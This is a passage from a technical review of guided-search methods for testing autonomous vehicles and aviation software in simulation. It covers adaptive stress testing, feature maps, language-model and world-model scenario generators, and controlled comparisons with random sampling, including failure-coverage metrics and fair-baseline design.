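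Surrogates are inaccurate where the system violates their assumptions. A standard Gaussian process assumes that the margin changes smoothly, so it will spread the sudden drop at 9° over all the angles between the nearest tests, and it may report low uncertainty for the wrong values. With many parameters, most scenarios are far from any test, so their uncertainty is nearly the same. Fitting also slows down as runs accumulate, because the time for the standard calculation grows with the cube of their number. Any failure the surrogate predicts must still be confirmed in the simulator.

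Guided search can also look for the edge of a failure region instead of its lowest point. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) defines performance boundaries as places where a small change in the test causes a large change in the outcome. In *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2018) developed adaptive search algorithms that try to find these boundaries in as few runs as possible. They then cluster the scenarios by the resulting mode of performance and rank them by how well they reveal a change in the system's behaviour. Scenarios near a boundary are useful for this because a small change to the software may flip their results.

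The simplest boundary search repeatedly halves the interval between a pass and a failure. In the cut-in, run 7 crashed with a gap of 18 m and the sun at 6°, and the same gap at 81° would be a pass. Repeatedly halving the interval between those angles gives passes at 43.5°, 24.8°, 15.4° and 10.7°, then a crash at 8.3°. These five runs place the threshold between 8.3° and 10.7°, which a search for the lowest margin would not have done. In many dimensions, the program can search for the boundary with a Gaussian process by choosing points where the predicted margin is close to zero relative to its uncertainty. A boundary search needs a crash to start from, or a model that predicts one, and it can miss a small failure region between passing tests.

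### Adaptive stress testing

In the cut-in search, the program fixes the whole scenario before the run starts. Adaptive stress testing instead chooses a disturbance at every time step, such as a gust of wind or another driver's braking. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses this method to look for the most likely path to a failure. Likelihood matters because the search can almost always find some failure, such as a crash caused by an oncoming car swerving into the lane at the last moment.

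They set up the search as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The state s is that of the whole simulation, the action is the disturbance x, and a model of the environment supplies p(x | s), the probability density of that disturbance. The reward is

- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the run has ended in a failure;
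- −d, where d is the miss distance, if it has ended without one;
- log p(x | s) at every earlier step.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that fail, the most likely one has the highest total.

One example is the cut-in with a 20 m gap and a high sun. In each half-second, the leading vehicle either holds its speed (probability 0.95) or brakes at 8 m/s² (probability 0.05).

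| Leading vehicle | Outcome | Sum of log-probabilities | Total if R_E = 0 | Total if R_E = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds its speed for 2.5 s | Misses by 6.7 m | −0.3 | −6.9 | −6.9 |
| Brakes in the first half-second, then holds | Crash in the fourth step | −3.1 | −3.1 | 96.9 |
| Brakes for three steps | Crash in the third step | −9.0 | −9.0 | 91.0 |

Without a bonus, the safe run scores better than the less likely crash. A bonus of 100 puts both crashes ahead of the safe run, with the likelier crash first. Once the search has found a crash, it tries only to find a likelier one, regardless of severity.

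The likelihood term also changes where a search ends. Suppose long gaps are more common on the road than short ones and every sun elevation is equally likely. The most likely failing cut-in then has a low sun and a gap just under 18.3 m, so the search ends at a crash that depends on the sun.

**Tree search** is one way to maximise the reward, and it suits simulators whose state is hidden. Lee and colleagues used it to test prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, which they had only as compiled software. They could not set the system's internal state, so their search chose the seed of the simulator's random-number generator at each step. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same run, so the search can return to any point by replaying the seeds that led there.

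Each iteration starts at the beginning of the encounter. At a branch point already in the tree, the algorithm takes the seed with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n),

where Q is the average total reward from that step onwards, n is the number of runs that used the seed, N is the number that passed through the branch point, and c sets the strength of exploration. Say one seed averages −20 over 40 runs and another averages −60 over 5. With c = 100, as in these experiments, their values are about 11 and 27, and the algorithm tries the second seed because it knows less about it. From time to time it adds a new seed, up to a limit of about 25 after 100 visits. When a run leaves the tree, the algorithm adds one branch point and finishes the run with random seeds, which amounts to random sampling from the disturbance model. It then updates the averages. At the end it returns the best sequence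 of seeds, and an engineer can replay the failure exactly.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 iterations each, and found near mid-air collisions in 18. In a near mid-air collision, the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to an instruction to climb, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. For the remaining 82 encounters, the researchers could not tell whether the search had missed a near mid-air collision or none was reachable. With three aircraft, some near mid-air collisions arose because every aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and all were told to follow the same climb rate, a weakness the developers already knew about.

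"Most likely" means most likely under the disturbance model. Some of these collisions required sudden vertical manoeuvres that pilots rarely make. Lee and colleagues believe such manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts, because the simulator omits the traffic alerts that would have warned the pilots earlier.

**Policy-gradient methods** train a neural network, called the policy, to choose the disturbances. The policy takes the state as input and outputs probabilities for the next disturbance. The program executes a batch of runs, makes disturbances that led to above-average totals more probable and the others less probable, and repeats. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) names trust region policy optimization as one option. This method limits how far the probabilities can shift in one update, because a batch gives only a noisy estimate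 of which disturbances raise the total.

In one example from Koren and colleagues, a car approaches a crosswalk at 11.2 m/s from 35 m away. The disturbances are a pedestrian's movements and errors in the car's sensors. A run without a collision incurs a penalty of 100,000 plus 10,000 times the final distance between the car and the pedestrian, so early in training the network learns to bring them close together. Training produces a policy that can react to the state of each run, whereas tree search returns particular recorded paths. But the policy may settle on one crash and repeat it. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive stress testing can converge on a local solution and needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario.

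**The differential form** looks for failures that a baseline system avoids. Two simulators run side by side with the same seeds, one with the system under test and one with the baseline. Let F₁ be 1 if the system under test fails and 0 otherwise, and F₂ the same for the baseline. The total reward is

R_E (F₁ − F₂) − d₁ (1 − F₁) + d₂ (1 − F₂) + the log-probabilities from both simulators.

The search looks for scenarios in which the first system fails and the second, the baseline, does not. This suits regression testing, where the baseline is the previous version of the software.

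Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was due to replace. They kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting encounters. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained a near mid-air collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and they came from just 10 starting encounters. Another 39 paths, from 22 starting encounters, contained one with TCAS but not with ACAS X. Paths from the same start may be variations on one event, so it is probably fairer to compare the numbers of starting encounters than the numbers of paths. As with other guided searches, neither pair of numbers is a failure rate.

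### Keeping the failures different

A search that rewards only danger has no reason to leave a failure it has already found. Novelty search goes to the other extreme and rewards a run for being unlike earlier ones. The tester describes each run by a few features b of what happened, and the score is the average distance to the k most similar earlier runs:

novelty = (1/k) × the sum of distances from b to its k nearest neighbours.

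Novelty search compares behaviour, whereas adaptive random testing compares inputs. If the features of the cut-in include reaction time, the first run with a low sun stands out, even at a gap of 50 m, where the margin shows little danger. The same run looks like every other if the only feature is the final lane. The method therefore depends on the tester guessing which differences matter, and it may collect many unusual but harmless runs.

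A feature map collects varied, dangerous scenarios by dividing a few chosen features into a grid and keeping the lowest-margin scenario in each cell. The program picks an occupied cell, mutates its scenario, runs the result, and stores it if the cell it falls in is empty or holds a scenario with a higher margin. For the cut-in, ten gap bands of 5 m and ten sun bands of 9° make 100 cells. In a complete map, all ten cells for gaps of 10 to 15 m contain crashes. In the next band, 15 to 20 m, only the cell with the lowest sun contains one, which shows the engineer that the sun matters. Gap bands of 10 m would hide this effect, because every cell in the first band would keep the crash at a 10 m gap. Finer grids avoid this problem but need more runs, and the number of cells multiplies with each added feature.

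Stein variational gradient descent moves a set of points, called particles, so that they approach dangerous areas without piling up. Liang and colleagues use it in their program PToP. For N particles, the movement of particle i is

φ(xᵢ) = (1/N) Σⱼ [ k(xⱼ, xᵢ) τ ∇h(xⱼ) + β ∇ₓⱼ k(xⱼ, xᵢ) ].

Here h is the predicted hazard, and τ and β set the strengths of attraction and repulsion. The kernel k is 1 when two particles coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate. The first term pulls particles towards higher hazard, and the second pushes neighbours apart. Suppose two particles are at gaps of 30 m and 32 m, each has a pull of 0.5 towards shorter gaps, k = exp(−distance²/4), and β = 1. The formula shortens the first gap by 0.53 m and the second by only 0.16 m, so both particles move towards higher hazard while the distance between them grows.

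In PToP, each particle is a road user around the tested car. Adaptive random testing first picks a starting layout. A surrogate model trained on the near-miss scores of earlier runs then estimates the hazard from each of 20 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and the five most hazardous become particles. After the particles have moved, a separate method called KING steers the road users during the run, and the result is used to update the surrogate. The repulsion acts between road users in a single scenario, and the differences between scenarios come mainly from adaptive random testing.

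Liang and colleagues tested Apollo, an open-source driving system, with 400 runs per map and four repetitions. A violation could be a collision, crossing a solid line, running a red light or standing still for 15 seconds with a clear route ahead. The table gives the share of runs with a violation.

| Map | PToP | MOSAT | GARL | KING | PToP without adaptive random starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
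| Town1 | 23.06% | 19.38% | 18.06% | 21.00% | 20.21% |
| Town4 | 18.31% | 15.69% | 15.00% | 15.19% | 15.06% |
| Town7 | 30.13% | 24.00% | 24.63% | 26.13% | 27.19% |
| Town10 | 19.81% | 17.38% | 17.89% | 17.13% | 16.25% |

MOSAT and GARL both use NSGA-II, and GARL adds reinforcement learning to control the traffic. KING by itself starts from random layouts. PToP's gain of up to 27.68% is relative and comes from Town1, where it scores 23.06% against GARL's 18.06%, a difference of five percentage points. Against the best baseline on each map, PToP gains between 1.9 and 4.0 points. The p-value is below 0.05 in eight of the twelve comparisons, but these tests are fragile with only four repetitions. For KING on Town1, the published confidence interval runs from −2.3 to +1.0 points, which does not contain the 2.1-point gain in the averages.

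The last column helps separate the effects of the two stages. Without adaptive random starts, PToP combines random layouts, particle movement and KING's steering. It then finds about as many violations as KING with random layouts, slightly fewer on three maps and slightly more on one. The particles alone therefore seem to add little to the violation rate, although they spread the violations over more starting positions on three of the maps. Liang and colleagues did not test adaptive random starts without the particles, so the whole gain might come from the starts alone or from using both together.

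The particles can also collapse. When Liang and colleagues set τ to 5 instead of 1, the attraction overwhelmed the repulsion and the road users piled up unrealistically in one place.

### Language models and world models

The methods described so far vary numbers or actions that a person has defined in advance, whereas generative models can create the scene itself. Song and colleagues found 91 studies that use generative models to test driving systems. These models include large language models, vision-language models, which also process images, and diffusion models, which turn random noise into a scene step by step. The common problems were poor outputs, weak performance on situations that are rare in the training data, and the large amount of computing required.

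A generative model is part of a guided search only if test results affect what it produces next. *Generating Useful Accident Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, 2022) does this with ordinary optimisation. A model trained on real traffic compresses a scene into a short list of numbers and can expand such a list into plausible movements. The program starts with a real scene and adjusts its numbers until the planner under test collides. It then runs a second optimisation to find a way the planner could have avoided the crash. The traffic model keeps the scenes plausible, but it may also limit the search to the kinds of traffic it learned from.

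Do, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SPHINX*, argue that a collision is too crude a signal, because two crashes can have the same score and different causes. A car may notice a hazard too late, or notice it and fail to brake. SPHINX therefore looks inside the driving network. For each frame of a run it calculates the share of the network's visual attention that falls outside relevant areas such as lanes and vehicles (Γ), the uncertainty of the controls (U), and the change in the controls since the last frame (Δ). A weighted sum,

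ρ = λ₁Γ + λ₂U + λ₃Δ,

marks the frames that deserve attention. A vision-language model examines the frames around each peak, labels the driving as reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable, and writes a diagnosis. A language model turns the diagnosis into a plan for a new scenario, and a compiler translates the plan into a simulator program. SPHINX rejects or repairs scenarios that will not run, break the laws of physics or traffic rules, or no longer reproduce the diagnosed weakness. It retrains the network on the rest and starts again with the new version.

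In one case, a car met a wrong-way driver, kept its throttle open and braked only in the last frame shown. SPHINX generated scenes with the same junction in which the car had to slow down early, and others that kept the wrong-way vehicle but changed the background. (Such scenes sit awkwardly with a filter that is supposed to require background vehicles to obey their travel direction.)

This feedback gives more information than a margin, but it requires access to the network's internals and a correct diagnosis. To check the explanations, Do and colleagues hid the highlighted image regions in a 13-frame sequence. This changed the steering, while hiding random patches had almost no effect. The result supports the heatmaps for one short sequence but does not test the written diagnoses.

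The main results for SPHINX measure how retraining on its scenarios affects driving networks. Four networks completed 22 to 37% of critical scenarios before retraining and 86 to 93% after retraining with SPHINX. When retrained with LLM-Attacker, another language-model generator, they completed 58 to 70%. The test set pooled scenarios from all the generators compared, so each network was tested partly on scenarios from the generator used to retrain it. The results suggest that SPHINX produces useful training data, but they do not show how many failures it finds per simulator run.

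World models replace much of the simulator. Waymo (2026) built one for its driverless cars on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive environments. *Genie 3*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk, reports that the general model runs at 24 frames per second at 720p resolution, with minutes of consistent interaction. Waymo's version also generates lidar data, so it can simulate a scene for both the cameras and the lidar. Waymo's engineers can change the car's driving to see what would have happened, rearrange the road layout, signals and other road users, or describe the weather, the time of day or an entire scene in words. The examples include a tornado and an elephant. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

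People steer this process. Waymo describes no mechanism that scores a run and uses the result to choose the next scene. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluation. There is therefore no public evidence on how closely the car's behaviour in these scenes matches its behaviour on the road.

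A guided method could use such a model as its simulator, with the layout controls as parameters. Text prompts would be harder to search because a phrase like "early morning" could mean the sun is at 6° or 12°, and in the cut-in that difference determines whether the car reacts in time.

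## Controlled comparisons with random sampling

Published comparisons of guided search and random sampling differ on which method does better, partly because they use different measures. Guided search usually produces more failing runs, but random sampling comes much closer, and sometimes does better, when researchers count kinds of failure or measure how much of a failure region the tests reach.

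### More failing runs

One of the widest reported gaps between guided search and random sampling comes from aviation. An airliner's flight management system guides it along a list of waypoints, and a component called the trajectory predictor computes the path between them, including the arc of each turn. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested a predictor then in development for commercial aircraft. Each test was a flight plan from San Francisco to Los Angeles with 12 waypoints and a wind at each. The test failed if the length of any arc differed by more than 10 feet from the length calculated from its angle and radius.

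Random sampling drew the waypoints and winds from fixed normal distributions. The guided method was adaptive stress testing with tree search, using a reward that also favoured larger discrepancies. Moss and colleagues also tested the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits the sampling distribution to the most promising results so far, and a baseline that drew routes from a navigation database. Each method ran the predictor 5,000 times.

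| Method | Failures in 5,000 tests | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 4,394 | Test 61 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | Test 249 |
| Random flight plans | 5 | Test 128 |
| Random routes from the database | 0 | None |

Tree search found 4,394 failures, almost 900 times as many as random flight plans did, but many of them may be near-copies. After about 500 tests the search began to exploit failures it had already found, and Moss and colleagues warn that some cases differ only slightly. Many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row. Some failures that only tree search found are more interesting, with two waypoints that were close together but not identical. In one of them the waypoints were about 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn ran about 3 nautical miles past its proper end.

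The early first failure is weak evidence that guidance helped. About 0.1% of random flight plans failed, so random sampling has roughly a 6% chance of finding a failure within 61 tests, and Moss and colleagues report only one run of each method.

In the database baseline, all 5,000 routes passed, with a worst discrepancy of about 2 inches. The failure rate for routes drawn this way is therefore below 0.06% with 95% confidence, so the failures seem to lie mostly in flight plans unlike the ones in the database. Moss and colleagues note that engineers would have to run each failure through the full flight management system to judge its effect on a flight.

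The gap was much smaller in *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues, 2021), a study of the open-source driving system Apollo. The study simulated a pedestrian crossing the road in front of the car. A genetic algorithm varied the pedestrian's path, the speeds and colours of the road users, the weather and the time of day. With 200 simulations of about 10 seconds each, the algorithm found about twice as many collisions as random sampling.

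Ebadi and colleagues tested a single scenario and did not report the number of repetitions or a significance test. When they repeated runs with the same settings, many of the collisions did not happen again, because Apollo's behavior can vary between runs. The simulator also gave Apollo the true positions of objects, so despite the paper's title, the collisions do not show whether Apollo's own sensing would have missed a pedestrian on a rainy night.

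### More failures, but few new kinds

In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a larger comparison on two prototypes of an automatic emergency braking system. Their scenarios had up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians, with value ranges from Euro NCAP's test protocols. They sorted crashes into five types: hitting the vehicle ahead, and hitting either pedestrian with the front or the side of the car.

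They compared random sampling and a genetic algorithm with combinatorial testing, which guarantees that every combination of a few parameter values appears in at least one test. If the gap can be short or long, the sun low or high, and the road wet or dry, there are eight possible scenarios, but four well-chosen ones contain every pair of values. For the braking systems, a suite covering all pairs needed 978 tests, and one covering all triples needed 21,418.

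Klück and colleagues built ten test suites with the genetic algorithm, each combining six separate searches, and ten random suites of 978 tests each. The averages below come from their counts for each suite.

| | Guided search | Random sampling | All pairs | All triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests per suite | 837–1,024 | 978 | 978 | 21,418 |
| Number of suites per system | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| First system: failures per suite | 198 | 39 | 36 | 1,851 |
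| First system: crash types found, out of 5 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 4 | 5 |
| Second system: failures per suite | 397 | 34 | 77 | 1,898 |
| Second system: crash types found, out of 5 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 5 | 5 |

On the first system, guided search found five times as many failures as random sampling, but on average only half a crash type more. On the second, it found nearly twelve times as many failures, but on average only a third of a type more. When all ten suites are pooled, both methods found the same crash types, all five on the first system and the same four of the five on the second.

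Klück and colleagues attribute the pattern on the first system to how easy the crashes were to find. One pedestrian steps out from the right, sometimes from behind parked vehicles. The other crosses from the left, in plain view and over a longer distance, so the car has more time to react. The search found crashes with the first pedestrian early and concentrated on them, which left fewer tests for the second. The search suites also contained slightly fewer of the possible value pairs than the random suites (76% versus 80%).

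Five crash types are a coarse measure, so the search might still have exposed more faults within a type.

### When the baseline misses collisions

*Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) presents MORLOT, a tool that uses reinforcement learning to change the weather and the behaviour of other road users during each run. It searches for violations of several requirements at once. Ul Haq and colleagues tested it on TransFuser, a neural network that was then the highest-ranked publicly available system on the CARLA simulator's leaderboard. After more than 600 hours of computation, they reported that MORLOT was significantly more effective and efficient than random search and two evolutionary methods.

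*Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with random search and got a different result. It used the same driving system and the same three routes (a straight road, a left turn and a right turn). Each scenario also had a vehicle ahead and a pedestrian. The six requirements were to keep to the lane, avoid the vehicle, avoid the pedestrian, avoid fixed objects such as traffic lights, finish the route in time, and obey traffic rules. Each method had 20 four-hour runs per route, twice as many runs as in the original study.

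While inspecting the original code, Giamattei and colleagues found a setting that controlled how the program detected violations. MORLOT counted a collision whenever the simulator's collision sensor registered one. With the default setting, the random baseline ignored the sensor and counted a collision only if the calculated distance between two objects fell to zero. In most crashes that the sensor registered, this distance came close to zero without reaching it, so the random baseline did not count them. The setting affected the detection of lane violations in the same way.

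Giamattei and colleagues ran the random baseline with each setting. The table gives the average number of violations per run, summed over the six requirements.

| Route | MORLOT | Random, with the sensors | Random, distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With distance-only detection, MORLOT seems to find three to five times as many violations as random sampling, but the two are within 7% of each other on every route when the sensors are on. On the left turn, switching on the sensors raised the random baseline's count of collisions with the vehicle ahead from 0 to 9.2 per run, even though the same random process generated the scenarios. MORLOT and the corrected baseline each found violations of two to four of the six requirements per run, and the difference between them was not significant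 on any route.

MORLOT did no better than chance because of how it represented states. It uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much reward each action has led to in each state and normally picks the action with the highest value. The method learns only when it meets the same state again. MORLOT described each state with 19 variables, such as positions, speeds and fog, and stored their exact values as text, so two states counted as different even if the only difference was a speed of 7.31 m/s instead of 7.32 m/s. The table gained a new row at almost every step, and MORLOT could rarely reuse what it had learned.

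MORLOT's rewards also misdirected its search. For most requirements, the reward was one divided by the distance to a violation, and MORLOT pursued whichever unviolated requirement currently had the highest reward. The car often passes close to traffic lights and signs, so the reward for colliding with a fixed object was often high. In the replication, MORLOT spent much of its remaining time searching for such a collision, but neither it nor random sampling ever produced one.

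### What a better learner gained

Giamattei and colleagues then tried to remove these weaknesses. They kept only one requirement, avoiding the vehicle ahead, and replaced the table with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. The network gives similar estimates for similar states, so it can apply what it has learned to states it has not encountered. They again gave each method 20 four-hour runs per route, but this time the random baseline used the sensors from the start.

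On the straight road and the right turn, the deep Q-network caused about twice as many collisions as random sampling, and both differences were significant. On the straight road, its first collision also came about an hour earlier on average. But random sampling had averaged only 1.5 collisions per run on the straight road and 0.45 on the right turn in the replication, so doubling the number may mean only one or two more collisions in 4 hours. Q-learning with a table still did no better than random sampling, even with a single requirement.

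On the left turn, the deep Q-network did significantly worse than random sampling. It received a large reward for a collision and a small one at every step for being close to the tested car. Because collisions were rare, it mostly learned to collect the small rewards. It steered the vehicle in front to bring it closer to the tested car. This reduced the average distance but seldom caused a crash on this route. The same behaviour worked on the other two routes, where steering to one side ran the vehicle into obstacles on the right, leaving its tail in the tested car's lane.

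The road layout also helped random sampling do well on the left turn. Only 4 of the 17 actions changed the throttle or steering of the vehicle ahead, each by a small amount, and random choices often cancelled each other out. The vehicle therefore drove roughly straight into an obstacle at the start of the bend and stopped where the tested car would hit it.

In the collisions on all three routes, the vehicle ahead stopped partly in the tested car's lane and the car failed to avoid it. The deep Q-network may therefore have found twice as many examples of one weakness without finding another.

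### Reaching the whole failure region

To learn the conditions under which a system fails, an engineer needs failures from throughout a failure region. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) argue in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* that multi-objective searches are poorly suited to finding them, because the Pareto front has too few dimensions to cover the region.

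Suppose a search on a self-parking car tries to minimise the distance to a pedestrian and maximise the car's speed at the closest point. A run fails if the distance is below 1 m and the speed is above 1 m/s. On a graph of distance against speed, the failing runs fill an area. A run at 0.3 m and 2 m/s dominates one at 0.6 m and 1.5 m/s, so the search favours the more dangerous run and tends to discard the other, although both fail. As the search converges, it approaches the Pareto front, which is only a curve along the edge of the area.

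With m objectives, the scores of failing scenarios can fill m dimensions, but the front has at most m − 1. Sorokin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the scenarios themselves. If the failure region has n dimensions, one for each parameter, the scenarios on the front form a set with at most n − 1 dimensions. Tests that converge on this set miss most of the failure region, however many are run.

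The argument requires the failing scores to fill all m dimensions, and sometimes they don't. When the two objectives in the cut-in are a low margin and a long gap, every score lies on one of two lines, because the margin is the gap minus either 13.3 m or 18.3 m. Every scenario with the sun below 9° is then on the front, including all the failures that depend on the sun.

The argument also concerns where a search ends up, but a tester can keep the failures found along the way. Any finite set of tests leaves gaps, even a random one. Random tests gradually fill the region as their number grows, while tests confined to a curve cannot. Testers have to measure how much this matters within a realistic budget.

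Sorokin and colleagues therefore introduced a coverage distance, which they call Coverage Inverted Distance. It requires a reference set Z of failures spread evenly over the failure region. If A is the set of failures that a method found, then

coverage distance = (1/|Z|) × the sum, over every z in Z, of the distance from z to the nearest failure in A.

A lower coverage distance is better. For example, suppose every gap from 10 to 20 m fails. Ten failures spaced 1 m apart, from 10.5 to 19.5 m, have a coverage distance of 0.25 m. If five are at 10 m and five at 20 m, the coverage distance is 2.5 m, and if all ten are at 10 m, it is 5 m. All three sets contain ten failures, so counting failures would not distinguish them.

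Sorokin and colleagues tested an industrial automated parking system in a simulator, with a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstacle. They varied three parameters: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts to walk. To build the reference set, they simulated every combination of 25 values for each parameter, or 15,625 simulations. They then ran each method ten times, with 2,000 simulations per run. The guided methods were NSGA-II, a version of NSGA-II with an extra objective that rewards distance from earlier tests, and OMOPSO, which moves a swarm of candidate scenarios towards the best ones found so far.

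The table gives the average coverage distance for three definitions of failure. Stricter definitions require the car to be closer to the pedestrian, moving faster, or both.

| Definition of failure | Share of reference runs that fail | Random sampling | NSGA-II | NSGA-II with diversity | OMOPSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 3.6% | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| Medium | 0.6% | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
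| Strict | 0.4% | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

Random sampling has the lowest average in every row. Its advantage over NSGA-II was significant for the loose and medium definitions but not for the strict one. Its advantage over the version with the diversity objective was significant only for the loose definition.

NSGA-II nevertheless found many more failures than random sampling, with 429 against 89 in one run using the loose definition and 111 against 10 using the strict one. Its failures were bunched together, while those from random sampling were scattered over the region. NSGA-II also found its first failure sooner, after an average of 1.5, 4.5 and 3.4 iterations for the three definitions, compared with 5, 7 and 10 for random sampling. An iteration here must contain several simulations, because at these failure rates random sampling needs about 28, 174 and 252 simulations on average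 to find a failure. On this system, NSGA-II is therefore the better choice for finding a single failure quickly, but random sampling is more useful for mapping the region.

**The digit experiment** distorted images of a handwritten 5 until a digit-reading neural network misread them, with 1,000 attempts per run and 20 different starting images. Random sampling again had a significantly better coverage distance than every guided method. This is a weaker test of guided search because the network already misread 18% to 27% of the reference images, and when failures are that common, random sampling can find many varied ones without guidance.

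Averaged over both systems, the diversity mechanisms closed about half the gap between NSGA-II and random sampling. Sorokin and colleagues chose the guided methods' settings through preliminary experiments, which should have favoured those methods.

The result may not carry over to larger problems. Random sampling did well because 2,000 tests produced a fair number of failures even under the strict definition, which counted 0.4% of them, or 8, as failures. At the 0.001% rate in the earlier example, 2,000 random tests would have only a 2% chance of finding any failure, and coverage would be zero if they found none. The parking results already suggest this limit, since random sampling's advantage over NSGA-II was no longer statistically clear under the strict definition.

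The measurement also becomes impractical as parameters are added. With 25 values for each of ten parameters, the reference set would need about 95 trillion simulations. Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that the method becomes difficult beyond about three parameters and suggest using surrogate models or artificial mathematical problems instead. Results for realistic scenarios would then depend on how well these substitutes resemble the real system.

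### Two meanings of diversity

Two other studies seem to disagree about diversity. Ebadi and colleagues reported that the failures their genetic algorithm found were more diverse than those from random sampling. According to Sorokin and colleagues, Humeniuk and colleagues' 2023 study of a lane-keeping system found that random search produced more diverse tests than NSGA-II.

Ebadi and colleagues scaled every parameter to the range from −1 to 1 and measured the average straight-line distance from each failing test to the others. The averages ranged from 4.1 to 4.7 for the genetic algorithm and from 3.2 to 4.2 for random sampling. But tests can have a high average distance without being evenly spread. In the example with failing gaps from 10 to 20 m, the ten evenly spaced failures are 3.7 m apart on average. The failures in the two clusters at the ends are 5.6 m apart on average, so they count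 as more diverse even though they leave the middle of the region untested.

Their measure also includes parameters that may have had no effect. Apollo received the true positions of objects, so the colour of a pedestrian's clothes probably could not change how Apollo drove. Two collisions that differed only in this colour would still count as different.

Humeniuk and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of elements two sets share divided by the number of distinct elements across both. If one road has a left bend, a straight and a sharp right bend, and another has a left bend, a straight and a gentle right bend, they share two of four distinct elements, so their similarity is 0.5. Replacing the gentle right bend with a roundabout would leave it at 0.5. Unlike straight-line distance, Jaccard similarity depends only on how many elements differ, not on how much they differ.

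The searches also differed. Ebadi and colleagues' genetic algorithm had a single combined objective, changed nearly every scenario by random mutation and did not use crossover. It ran only 200 simulations, which left it little time to converge. Humeniuk and colleagues used NSGA-II, which normally includes crossover.

Both findings can therefore be correct, and neither establishes that one method generally finds more diverse failures. Neither measure uses a reference set of known failures, so neither can show which parts of a failure region the tests missed. The parking and digit experiments are better evidence on that question, and they favour random sampling, at least for small problems with fairly common failures.

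### What makes a baseline fair

The MORLOT case shows why it is important to judge all methods with the same oracle. The safest way to do this is to record every run and have one program judge all the recordings, without regard to which method produced them. If a type of failure never appears under one method but is common under another, as with the baseline's collisions with the vehicle ahead, that is a good reason to check the detector before attributing the difference to the search.

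Random sampling also needs a sensible distribution, and calling it "random" does not specify one. In the braking study, 286 of the 21,418 tests in the all-triples suite ended with the second system hitting the second pedestrian head-on. At that rate, the 9,780 random tests should have included about 131 such crashes, but they included none. The two methods used the same parameters and constraints, but they must have given very different weight to the scenarios that cause this crash. A paper should state how its baseline draws each value and handles invalid combinations, and the guided search should start from the same distribution.

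A guided method's budget should ideally include both the time spent choosing tests and the simulations used to tune its settings, since random sampling has few settings to tune. When many machines are available, the comparison should also account for time spent waiting for earlier results. With 100 machines and one-minute simulations, 2,000 random tests take 20 minutes. NSGA-II with 40 scenarios per generation needs 50 generations to run the same number of tests. Each generation must wait for the one before, so the search takes at least 50 minutes and leaves 60 machines idle.

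The time budget can also decide the result. For about the first 50 minutes, the deep Q-network chose many actions at random to explore and performed like the random baseline. A one-hour comparison would have shown almost no benefit on the routes where it later did twice as well. Plotting the number of failures against time avoids this problem.

The number of failures found by guided search can vary widely between repetitions. On the second braking system, five of the ten search suites found between 109 and 244 failures, and the other five found between 588 and 661. If a repetition is equally likely to fall in either group, there is a one-in-four chance that all three repetitions in a three-repetition study will fall in the same group.

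When the tested system can behave differently in the same scenario, chance crashes can inflate a guided search's failure count. Suppose a scenario causes a crash in only one run out of five. Random sampling may try it once, but if a guided search records the crash, it may then run 100 close variants and record about 20 more. Researchers can limit this inflation by rerunning every failing scenario the same number of times for both methods and reporting how often the failure recurs.

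Guided search should be compared with other simple methods as well as random sampling. In the braking study, the all-pairs suite had as many tests as a random suite and was also chosen without using earlier test results. It found four crash types on the first system and all five on the second, more than the guided suites found on average on either system. However, Klück and colleagues ran only one all-pairs suite per system. A guided method that beats random sampling may therefore find fewer kinds of failure than a well-planned fixed set of tests.

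## Estimating how often failures occur

Before releasing a car, a developer needs to know how it will fail and how often. Counting the failures from a guided search doesn't measure how often, because the search makes dangerous scenarios more common than they are on the road. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, simulated a driving system on 400 m of two-lane highway. Among cars that behaved like ordinary drivers, it crashed about once in 6 million runs. When a program occasionally made another car do something dangerous, the same system crashed about once in 300 runs, or 20,000 times as often.

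### The cost of plain sampling

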